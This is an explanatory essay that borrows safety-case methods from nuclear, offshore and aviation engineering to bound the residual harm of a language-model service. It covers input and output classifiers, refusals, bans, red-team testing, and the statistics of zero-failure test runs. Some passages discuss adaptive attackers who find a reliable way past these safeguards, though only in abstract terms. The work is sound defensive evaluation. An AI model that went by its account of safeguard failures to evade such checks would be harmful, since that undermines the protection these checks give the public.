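# Bounding the harm that remains after a language model's safeguards have acted

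## How a safety case limits the harm that remains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms write safety cases, and so do manufacturers of pacemakers and aircraft. Usually a regulator or customer must be convinced by the argument before the system may run. This definition is close to the one in the British military's Defence Standard 00-56. Pasman and Rogers point out in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?* that the standard's wording is entirely qualitative, although the target behind it is usually a number. For example, a company that claims its pacemaker has a failure rate of at most 0.00001 a year must produce persuasive evidence for that figure.

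The British offshore industry's use of safety cases dates from the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, a fire on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a change in regulation. *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) describes this change as a move from prescribing measures to setting goals. An operator must now show that it has identified the major accident hazards, assessed the risks and put adequate controls in place. It cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case, which it must review at least every five years.

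A plant operator cannot promise that nothing will go wrong, but can argue for a limit on how often harm will still occur once protection is in place. This residual harm includes harm that occurs because the protection failed, harm that occurs although it worked, and harm that arrives by a route it did not cover. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) applies this kind of argument to an AI assistant. In its hypothetical example, a developer argues that misuse of the assistant will not push the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. It is unclear whether a real developer could support such a limit as well as a plant operator can. The answer depends on the parts that make up the limit, which engineers worked out for plants.

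### Barriers and demands

A barrier is anything placed between a hazard and harm, such as a relief valve, an automatic shutdown or an operator who reacts to an alarm. A demand is an occasion on which a barrier has to act, such as a pressure surge. In *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*, Duijm (2017) draws each barrier with a dangerous condition before it and two possible conditions after it, one if the barrier fails and one if it succeeds. He uses "barrier" only for measures that respond to danger as it arises. He classes inspection, training and maintenance separately as management measures, because people schedule them in advance. The quality of the barriers depends on these measures. In his worked example of a chemical reactor, imperfect audit scores for management, most of them between 75 and 86 per cent, double the expected frequency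 of the worst accident.

The usual measure of a barrier's quality is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the barrier fails when it is needed. Stanley gives the example of an emergency shutdown system that may fail once in 1,000 demands, a pfd of 0.001.

This measure suits equipment that seldom has to act. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a dangerous fault in such equipment can stay hidden for a long time and does no damage until a demand arrives. Engineers therefore want to know the chance that the equipment is in a failed state when a demand arrives. Where demands are frequent or constant, a dangerous failure may lead straight to an accident, so engineers ask how often the equipment fails instead. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the dividing line at one demand a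 year.

### The arithmetic of an event tree

Engineers combine these quantities in an event tree. The tree starts from one initiating event and forks at each barrier, upwards for success and downwards for failure, until every path has reached an outcome. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide by authors from NASA and Idaho National Laboratory, work through a small one. The initiating event happens 0.1 times per unit of time, say a year. System A should deal with it, and fails with probability 0.02. System B then has to act, and fails with probability 0.03. The frequency of that path is

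0.1 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.00006 a year.

The tree also has longer paths. If A fails and B works, System C must work too, and it fails with probability 0.03. If C fails, the crew can still limit the damage, and succeeds 95 times in 100. The path in which the crew succeeds ends in a milder accident and has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95, or about 0.000055 a year. If the crew fails, the severe outcome follows, which adds roughly 0.000003 a year to the 0.00006.

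The initiating event is given as a frequency and everything after it as a probability, so their product is a frequency. Each probability is conditional on what happened earlier along the path. For example, the 0.03 for System B is the chance that B fails given that the initiating event has occurred and A has failed. Engineers can use B's ordinary failure record for that number only if neither A's failure nor its cause affects B's chance of failing. The last barrier can fail without causing harm (the vessel may burst with nobody near it), so the frequency of harm along a path is the frequency of the initiating event, times the chance that each barrier fails, times the chance that harm follows.

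Some harm can remain even when a barrier works. In the guide's larger example, drilling lets high-pressure fluid into an oil well, and the crew notices only after the fluid has passed the valves on the sea floor. If the last of those valves then cuts the pipe and seals the well, the barrier has worked, but some fluid has still escaped. Cross and Youngblood record this outcome as a controlled well with a limited release.

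### A sum for the harm that remains

The paths of an event tree, plus whatever the tree leaves out, reduce to a short sum. It is a simplification made here to keep the parts apart, and no standard prescribes it:

F = N[q·h1 + (1 − q)·h2] + u

F is the number of harmful events a year. N is the number of demands a year, and q is the chance that the barriers, taken together, fail on a demand. The chance of harm is h1 if the barriers fail and h2 if they work. The last term, u, is the yearly frequency of harm by unanalysed pathways, which are routes to harm that the safety case does not include.

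Suppose a plant has 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years, and two independent barriers, each with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01. Both fail on one demand in 10,000, so q is 0.0001. If harm is certain once both have failed, h1 is 1, and barrier failures cause 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1 = 0.00001 harms a year.

Suppose that one time in a thousand, somebody is harmed even though the barriers worked. For instance, a relief valve opens as designed, but the gas it vents reaches a worker. Then h2 is 0.001, and the expected harm when the barriers work is 0.1 × 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.0001 harms a year. This is ten times the harm from barrier failures, so an engineer who reported only the chance that the barriers fail would leave out most of the harm.

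The reason is that the bracket equals h2 + q(h1 − h2), which can never drop below h2 as long as failure is worse than success, however good the barriers become. If the operator installs a third independent barrier, also with a pfd of 0.01, harm from barrier failures falls a hundredfold, to 0.0000001 a year, but the total, excluding u, falls only from 0.00011 to about 0.0001.

Duijm's reactor has the same structure with more realistic numbers. A runaway reaction brings the contents to the boil about 0.0000865 times a year, and the vessel has a relief valve with a pfd of 0.001. When the valve fails, the vessel bursts, which happens about 0.0000000865 times a year. When the valve opens, the vessel survives but its contents go into the surroundings. This happens about 0.0000864 times a year, so releases are a thousand times as frequent as bursts. Whether this is a good result depends on what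 counts as harm, and the analyst has to decide that before the other numbers are of much use. If only a burst counts, h2 is zero, but if any release counts, h2 is 1 and the valve has prevented no harm.

The sum also treats all demands as alike, all harms as equally bad, and every barrier as either working or failing. It takes N as fixed, whatever the barriers do. And q equals the product of the separate pfds only if the barriers fail independently. Stanley writes that offshore analysts have tended to presume independence, which the Macondo blowout of 2010 called into question. The term u stands outside the bracket because it covers routes to harm that nobody has linked to a known demand or barrier. For contributors missing from a risk model, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers its staff to separate bounding analyses.

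### Estimates and bounds

An estimate of F is someone's best value for it, while a bound is a value that F is argued not to exceed, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The two can differ widely even in a simple case. Suppose the best estimate of the pfd for each of the two plant barriers is 0.01, but the evidence rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only values above 0.03. The estimate for harm from barrier failures is still 0.00001 a year, but the bound is 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.00009, which is nine times as high. The guaranteed confidence in this bound is only 90 per cent, because either of the two 95 per cent statements could be wrong. The bound also assumes that the barriers are independent and that the demand rate is 0.1.

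A bound on F also requires a bound on every term. If engineers have tested their barriers thoroughly but guessed at h2, they have an estimate of F, and better tests of the barriers will not make it a bound.

Rare events make this harder because hardly anyone can check the answer against experience. Pasman and Rogers report that analysts who start from different but reasonable assumptions can get results orders of magnitude apart. They also describe Graydon and Holloway's review of twelve techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway constructed a case in which it gave an implausible answer. Pasman and Rogers take this as a sign of how hard it is to prove that the probability of a rare event is below some low value, rather than as evidence that the techniques are worthless.

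The safety case for the imaginary AI developer includes the claim that its evaluations "conservatively bound" the risk. Expert assessment is the evidence listed for the step from test results to risk, and Clymer and colleagues call their own risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The claim is therefore worded as a bound, but its support is much closer to what engineers would accept for an estimate.

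### Numerical limits and the duty to go lower

Regulators who set limits on such frequencies have mostly not asked for strict bounds. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Britain. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft out for consultation, gives inspectors two levels for each kind of risk. For accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people through radiation, immediately or eventually, the upper level is one accident in 100,000 years and the lower is one in ten million years. ONR considers a site's risk unacceptable if it is above the upper level. If it is below the lower level, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, provided the estimate is credible.

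These levels have no legal force of their own. In separate guidance, ONR compares its targets to reference levels and traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to government statements about the relative risk of different activities. The wider framework behind the 2026 draft is based on actual industrial data, so ONR wants operators to compare realistic, best-estimate figures with it. ONR accepts reasonably conservative assumptions where a best estimate is not practicable. Elsewhere in the safety case, it expects operators to use conservatism to offset uncertainty.

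Aviation uses a much smaller number with a different meaning. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning that its average probability per flight hour is on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this limit comes from an objective of less than one accident in ten million flight hours for all systems together. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that can each cause a fatal accident, dividing the objective by 100 gives one in a billion for each.

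So the nuclear figure covers all radiation accidents of that size at a site in a year, while the aviation figure covers one failure condition in one hour of flight. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, with 100 such conditions all at the limit, would average 0.0003 catastrophic failures a year. That total is correct only if the count of 100 is, and it leaves out any failure condition that nobody listed. The FAA does not rely on the number alone. It does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability, and it treats meeting the figure as some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough.

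British law adds a duty without a numerical limit. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in everyday use this has become the rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* traces the test to a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The operator weighs the money, time and trouble a further measure would take against the risk it would remove, and may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. ONR summarises this as asking what more the operator could do and why it should not do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. For familiar hazards, established good practice normally determines what is required without a calculation.

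Suppose the limit for this kind of harm in the plant example were 0.001 a year. The plant, at 0.00011, would meet it, and a limit alone would require nothing more. Under ALARP, the operator would still have to consider improvements. A third barrier would remove about 0.00001 harms a year. Halving h2, perhaps by piping the vented gas away from where people work, would remove about 0.00005. If the two cost the same, the operator would find it hard to justify buying the barrier and leaving the vent alone.

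Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer sets its own risk threshold rather than meeting one imposed from outside. It converts the qualitative risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, in a unit such as expected deaths per year or financial damage, and chooses one as the threshold.

### The safeguards of a language-model service

Clymer and colleagues describe an AI assistant that users reach through an account. The developer is hypothetical, but Clymer and colleagues chose safeguards that they expect leading companies to use. A harmful request meets these safeguards in roughly this order.

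An identity check at sign-up is meant mainly to stop banned users from returning under another name. When a user sends a request, a separate program called an input classifier sorts it as harmful or harmless, and immediately rejects and logs it if it is harmful. Requests that pass go to the model, which the developer has trained to refuse certain kinds of help. If the model answers, an output classifier examines the request and answer together, and can block the answer and log it before the user sees it.

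The developer uses the records for a slower safeguard against users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. These users receive a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, a member of staff reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the weaknesses discovered.

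In Duijm's terms, the classifiers and the refusals are barriers, since they respond to the request in front of them. The payments and the daily retraining are closer to maintenance. Bans are harder to classify because a ban does nothing about the request that has just succeeded, but makes that user's next ones less likely or more laborious. In the sum, it therefore affects N more than q. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, and the time they would have lost to a ban is added to their recorded time.

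### Harmful output, residual assistance and realised harm

It is usually clear when harm has occurred in an industrial plant, but people can mean several different things by a harmful result from a language model. It therefore matters which of these a developer has counted.

A harmful output is an answer that the service should not have given. A grader can recognise one from the text alone, without knowing who asked. Residual assistance is the help towards a harmful end that a user still gets from the service with its safeguards running. It depends on the user as well as the text, because an answer does not help someone who already knew it or cannot act on it. Realised harm is the damage that then occurs in the world, such as deaths, injuries or stolen money.

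Forbidden answers, real assistance and harm don't always occur together. A model can produce a forbidden answer that is wrong and so helps nobody. A user can also get real assistance without a forbidden answer, from replies that are each acceptable or from the part of an answer that appeared before the block. And most people with harmful plans may fail for reasons unrelated to the information they had.

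Clymer and colleagues measure assistance separately from realised harm. Their graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. To estimate realised harm, experts then judge how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would have occurred without the service and call the difference uplift. F is a total, so a developer who wants to know how much harm its service adds has to make the same subtraction.

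### The symbols in a service

| Symbol | In the plant | In the service | Evidence a developer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | pressure surges a year | harmful requests, or attempts at misuse, a year | logs, minus whatever the classifiers overlooked |
| q | all barriers fail on a surge | the safeguards fail to stop the harmful help | tests by people who try to get past them |
| h1 | harm after the barriers fail | harm after the user gets the full help | expert judgement |
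| h2 | harm although the barriers worked | harm from partial or permitted help | very little |
| u | harm by a route missing from the case | the same | none until the route comes to light |

Choosing a unit for N is difficult. A pressure surge is one event with one outcome, but a person planning serious harm would probably need many answers, and Clymer and colleagues count an attempt only when somebody has spent more than two weeks on it. If N counts requests, q is comparatively easy to test, but h1 becomes the chance that one answer leads to a disaster, which is hardly a meaningful number. If N counts attempts, h1 makes sense, but the meaning of q changes. For example, safeguards that miss one request in 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of missing at least one in a series of 100, if the misses were independent.

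The dividing line in IEC 61508 is also a problem, because it falls at one demand a year and a busy service receives far more harmful requests than that. Engineers would normally switch from a probability of failure on demand (pfd) to counting failures over time. A pfd can still be useful here as the share of harmful requests that get through, but it no longer describes a hidden fault that the first demand would reveal, because a classifier can be working perfectly and still miss a particular wording.

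Demands are hard to count for a related reason. A plant's pressure gauges work even when its relief valve fails, but the service relies largely on the safeguards themselves to recognise harmful requests. A request that passes all of them unnoticed is therefore missing from both the count of failures and the count of demands.

A developer can learn about q by paying a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards under controlled conditions. The result holds only for the methods the team tried. Unlike a pressure surge at a relief valve, a misuser may be an adaptive adversary, an attacker who changes approach in response to the safeguards. q can therefore rise after the test even if the service stays the same, which is why Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for as long as the service runs.

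For h1, the developer relies on experts to judge how often a person with unrestricted help would succeed. The experts have few past events to base their judgments on, but the question is well defined.

Of the quantities in the analysis, h2 is the hardest to observe. (By definition, nobody can observe u in advance either.) An operator can measure how much gas escapes through a relief valve, but when a service gives a permitted answer, no alarm or log entry marks it as suspicious. The user may combine the answer with material from elsewhere and act on it months later, if ever, and an investigator who found the harm would still have to work out how much the answer had contributed. Red-team tests capture part of this. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, testers may enter anything they like to obtain the information, and partial success earns a partial score, so the results can include help pieced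 together from harmless-looking replies. But the scores cannot show how much more often people with such help would go on to cause harm.

The scale of a service also makes h2 matter more. In the plant, with one demand in ten years, an h2 of 0.001 led to 0.0001 harms a year. A service that received an illustrative 10,000 harmful requests a year would need an h2 of one in 100 million to keep harms at the same rate.

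## What tests without a failure can prove

Engineers can test q, the chance that the barriers fail on a demand, more directly than any other term in the sum for residual harm. They put demands to a barrier and count the failures. Good barriers seldom fail, so the count is often zero. A count of zero limits how high the probability of failure on demand (pfd) can plausibly be, but it does not show that the pfd is zero.

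### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a barrier has a pfd of p, and engineers test it on n independent demands. It passes each test with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. At 95 per cent confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure support a pfd of at most 0.001, the figure in Stanley's example of an emergency shutdown system. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

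The 95 per cent means that if the true pfd were worse than the bound, the software would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). The probability that the pfd is below the bound may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on how likely a bad barrier was before testing.

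When some tests fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934. After k failures in n tests, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would happen 5 per cent of the time:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If k is zero, only (1 − p)ⁿ is left, and the formula becomes the one above.

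| Failures | 95% upper bound when n is large | Bound after 1,000 tests | Tests needed to claim a pfd of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.0030 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.0047 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.0063 | about 6,300 |

(Statistical software often prints a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent at each end. Its upper end after a clean run is 3.7/n.)

Engineers have to choose the number of tests beforehand. Suppose they plan 3,000 tests, see one failure, and then decide to continue to 4,740. A barrier with a pfd of 0.001 can now pass either with no failures in 3,000 tests or with only that one failure in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

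For equipment that runs continuously, we count hours instead of tests. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its flight software fails at most once in a billion hours. Software with exactly that failure rate would have a 5 per cent chance of running for three billion hours without a failure, so the manufacturer needs about three billion failure-free hours to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. That would take 342,000 years with one copy, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously.

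Suppose a language-model service receives a billion requests a year that its safeguards should stop. To claim fewer than one expected failure a year, the developer must show that the pfd is below one in a billion, which takes about three billion test requests without a failure. That is three years' worth of such requests. The proportion is the same for smaller services, so one that receives 10,000 such requests a year would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

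### The case against testing for very low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of flight software. Software fails when an input triggers a design fault that was there from the start, rather than by wearing out. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

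Engineers can instead fix each fault as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

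Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that repairs improve reliability less as testing continues, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that remain rarely cause any. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

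The main calculation is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing an observer's beliefs before the tests, and updates it with the results. An observer who has no prior belief about the failure rate and sees software run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another t hours without failing. Establishing an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that the software has an even chance of surviving a million, must already believe nearly that before testing.

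A target of one failure in a billion hours amounts to about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the target absurd, but they object that a manufacturer could meet it without anybody knowing until the aircraft had flown for a very long time. Aviation authorities avoided the problem by leaving software faults out of the numerical requirement and asking for good development practice instead.

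Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. If a system with the same reliability target receives one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is only 16 days. They exclude flight control because it handles ten or more inputs a second, so the failure probability per input would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The target for the language-model service, one in a billion per request, is about 360,000 times less strict. A developer can also run many requests in parallel, so three billion tests would be expensive but possible.

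Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence now depends more on whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each test passed. For a language model, the oracle is a person or program that grades answers. If a grading program raises a false alarm once in a million answers, a run of three billion answers will produce about 3,000 false alarms, which reviewers must check before they can call the run clean. If the program always overlooks one type of harmful answer, a clean run is no evidence that the model avoids that type.

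### Evidence from design

Besides test results, engineers may have experience with similar systems, a simple design, or a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accept all of these as evidence but think they add less than people hope. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten succeeded. If it had no other information about the method, it should expect the next project to succeed with probability 11/12. The remaining one-in-12 chance that the new product misses its target is far too high to support a claim of one in a billion. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes the company knows that the first ten products met such a target.

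In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He wants them to do so where possible, because a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. In a later article, Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal limit, such as a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The reliability an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

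Another option is to set a less demanding target for the software. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based safety system with a target probability of failure on demand of 0.001, backed by a hardwired system with a target of 0.0001. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support the software's target at 95 per cent confidence. Together, the two systems would reach a probability of one in ten million, but only if they fail independently.

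### Conservative Bayesian inference

To combine design evidence with test results, an assessor has to express the design evidence as a prior. A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of possible pfds, and hardly anyone has enough evidence to do that. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, that requires less detail.

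The assessor begins with a partial belief that the evidence supports, for example 75 per cent confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.00001. The evidence may include successful use elsewhere or careful analysis of the code (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). Many prior distributions are consistent with this belief. The method updates all of them with the test results and reports the lowest resulting confidence in the claim.

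Suppose the claim is that the pfd is at most 0.0001. The worst prior puts the whole 75 per cent at exactly 0.00001, the highest value that the belief allows, and the other 25 per cent just above 0.0001. The software then barely violates the claim in the bad case, which makes the bad case as hard as possible to detect by testing. If w is the initial confidence, a the value it refers to, and b the claimed limit, the confidence after n clean tests is

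w(1 − a)ⁿ / [w(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With the numbers above, it rises from 75 per cent to 88 per cent after 10,000 clean tests and 99 per cent after 40,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives bounds on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) after 100,000 tests without a failure, at 99 per cent confidence. The bound is 0.000037 if the assessor starts with some confidence that the software has no faults, and 0.000047 if that confidence is only that the pfd is at most 0.00001. An initial confidence of 70 per cent reproduces both figures. The ordinary bound, which uses no prior belief, is 4.6 divided by the number of tests, or 0.000046. Being 70 per cent sure beforehand that the software is fault-free therefore lowers the bound by only a fifth, and the weaker belief does not lower it at all.

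The worst prior depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, shows that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another gives a result that is too optimistic. This matters when assessing a system from operating experience, because people often want the risk of failure on the next demand rather than confidence in a fixed limit.

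Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is practically zero, but has no idea what it is otherwise. The chance that the system fails on its first demand could then be as high as 10 per cent. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance that it fails on the next one is at most about 0.00004. A very unreliable system would probably have failed by then, and a slightly unreliable one adds little risk, so the most pessimistic prior now puts the remaining 10 per cent of probability near a pfd of one in 1,000. Strigini (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that safe operation can gradually make up for doubts about the original safety argument.

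This does not benefit the people exposed to the first thousand demands. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of assessments made before operation that turned out to be badly wrong.

### Correlated tests

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent. If they are positively correlated, successes tend to cluster, as do failures. A faulty program may pass a long series of tests because they all happen to be easy for it, or because the oracle fails to detect the same error every time.

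Salako and Zhao represent this with two numbers, the pfd and the chance that a failure follows another failure. In the extreme case, the software either passes every test or fails every test. A system with a pfd of 0.0001 then has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing them all, whether there are ten or ten million, so passing the whole series is no stronger evidence than passing a single test.

Even a slight suspicion that tests are correlated can make a bound much weaker. In Salako and Zhao's example with 100,000 clean tests, the 99 per cent bound is 0.000047 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor assigns a 0.35 per cent probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times as high.

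More clean tests may not help. Suppose the assessor who began with 75 per cent confidence that the pfd was at most 0.00001 also has a 1 per cent belief in positive correlation. The worst-case confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001 then rises to about 97.5 per cent after roughly 55,000 clean tests, but falls to 34 per cent after 500,000 and to less than 1 per cent after a million.

This happens because even good software, with a pfd of 0.00001, has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 500,000 independent tests, while worse software whose results are perfectly correlated would almost certainly pass them. The longer the run without a failure, the more likely it becomes that the software is worse and its results are correlated. In their other paper, Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero in this way whenever the assessor allows for any positive correlation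 and the prior rules out perfect software.

The fall is partly due to the method's pessimism. Under the worst prior, half a million clean tests do not justify concluding that the pfd is well below 0.00001, because the assessor never claimed to have evidence for a pfd that low. Most engineers would draw that conclusion from the same tests. The result is best read as a warning that a longer run of clean tests cannot replace evidence about the quality of the tests.

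If the software might be perfect, tests without a failure no longer reduce confidence, because perfect software would pass them all. With 75 per cent initial confidence that the software is perfect and the same 1 per cent belief in correlation, confidence keeps rising but never exceeds 98.7 per cent. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system but do not expect it of driving software based on machine learning. A claim that a language model might be perfect would also be hard to defend.

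A few failures can increase the confidence that testing can provide. If test results were perfectly correlated, the software would pass every test or fail every test, so a mixture of passes and failures rules out perfect correlation. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required.

### Requests as tests of a language-model service

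A test result applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, because users at the two sites do different things. Suppose that 1 per cent of the harmful requests to a language-model service are in a language that the developer never tested. The safeguards could fail on every one of them, so after n tests without a failure, the bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.01 + 3/n. This stays above 1 per cent however many tests the developer runs in other languages.

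Unlike the designers of a new reactor, a developer with a running service can draw tests from real requests. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs 30 million requests to include 3,000 harmful ones. Selecting harmful requests with a classifier takes much less work, but it misses the ones that the classifier does not recognise. The same problem arises when counting demands.

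The developer could instead use tests that are harder than real requests. If the safeguards failed at least as often on the tests as in real use, a bound from a run without failures would also hold for real use. Engineers test a beam this way by loading it beyond the weight it will carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress, since it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under a heavier load. A request that looks difficult to a person may be easy for a classifier, and vice versa.

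The bound from a red-team test depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose 20 testers send 500 harmful requests each and none succeeds. If all 10,000 requests were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of success would be 0.0003 per request. But each tester follows a few ideas and learns from the previous answer, so one tester's requests are closely related. If only the testers are independent of one another, there have been 20 trials, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that a similar tester succeeds at least once in 500 requests is about 14 per cent.

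Counting hours of testing helps only if the chance of success is the same in every hour. People who keep trying usually learn something, so 200 testers who each spend ten hours without success are poor evidence about one person who spends 2,000 hours. Clymer and colleagues instead count attempts that each last more than two weeks. Supporting a claim that fewer than one such attempt in 1,000 succeeds would take about 3,000 attempts without a success, or at least 115 years of work.

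An adaptive adversary causes a deeper problem, because the pfd is an average over demands that arrive with fixed probabilities. A misuser who finds a request that works can repeat it and tell others about it. Suppose a developer has run three billion tests without a failure, and somebody then finds a method that gets past the safeguards every time. If 1% of the service's 10,000 harmful requests a year use that method, the safeguards fail 100 times a year. This can happen even if the tests were honest and the arithmetic was correct, because the tests were run on a different set of requests.

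Red-team testers adapt, as attackers do, so their results can support a claim about attackers with similar skill, time and knowledge. This claim weakens as knowledge spreads. One attacker's success also makes the next more likely, so their successes are positively correlated. Where the chance of failure changes over time, Salako and Zhao suggest using the probability of operating without failure for a stated period instead of a probability of failure on demand (pfd). A developer could, for instance, make such a claim for the next month, but would have to estimate how quickly attackers learn.

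Updates cause difficulties even without an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. Engineers must run the repaired program for a long time without a failure even to be confident that it is as reliable as the old one. When a reactor protection system fails a test, engineers normally fix it and begin a new series of tests.

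In Clymer and colleagues' example, retraining happens daily. If each version needed its own evidence, a bound of 0.0001 would take 30,000 clean tests a day, or about one every three seconds. A bound of one in a billion would take three billion a day, or about 35,000 a second.

Old evidence can still count if the developer can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) studies how much confidence such claims of improvement can support. Repeating the old tests is not enough to establish the claim, because the developer may have trained the new version on the requests that defeated the old one, so new tests are needed. The developer can also keep more of its old evidence by changing one safeguard at a time. If it replaces only the output classifier, its tests of the input classifier remain valid,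 although its tests of all the safeguards together do not.

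## Estimating rare harmful answers at the scale of a service

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse the same harmful request a thousand times and then answer it. Each request has its own probability of getting a harmful answer. If the model's refusals are a service's only safeguard, the chance q that the barriers fail on a demand is the average of these probabilities over all the harmful requests the service receives.

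Testers who draw only one answer to each request can easily miss rare harmful answers. Suppose that each of 1,000 test requests has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. The testers then have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing harmful, but a service that receives a million such requests will give about 100 harmful answers.

Sampling one answer per request also does not show how the risk varies between requests. An average of one in 10,000 could mean that every request has that chance of getting a harmful answer, or that one request in 10,000 always gets one and the rest never do. The second case is more dangerous because misusers can share the request that works.

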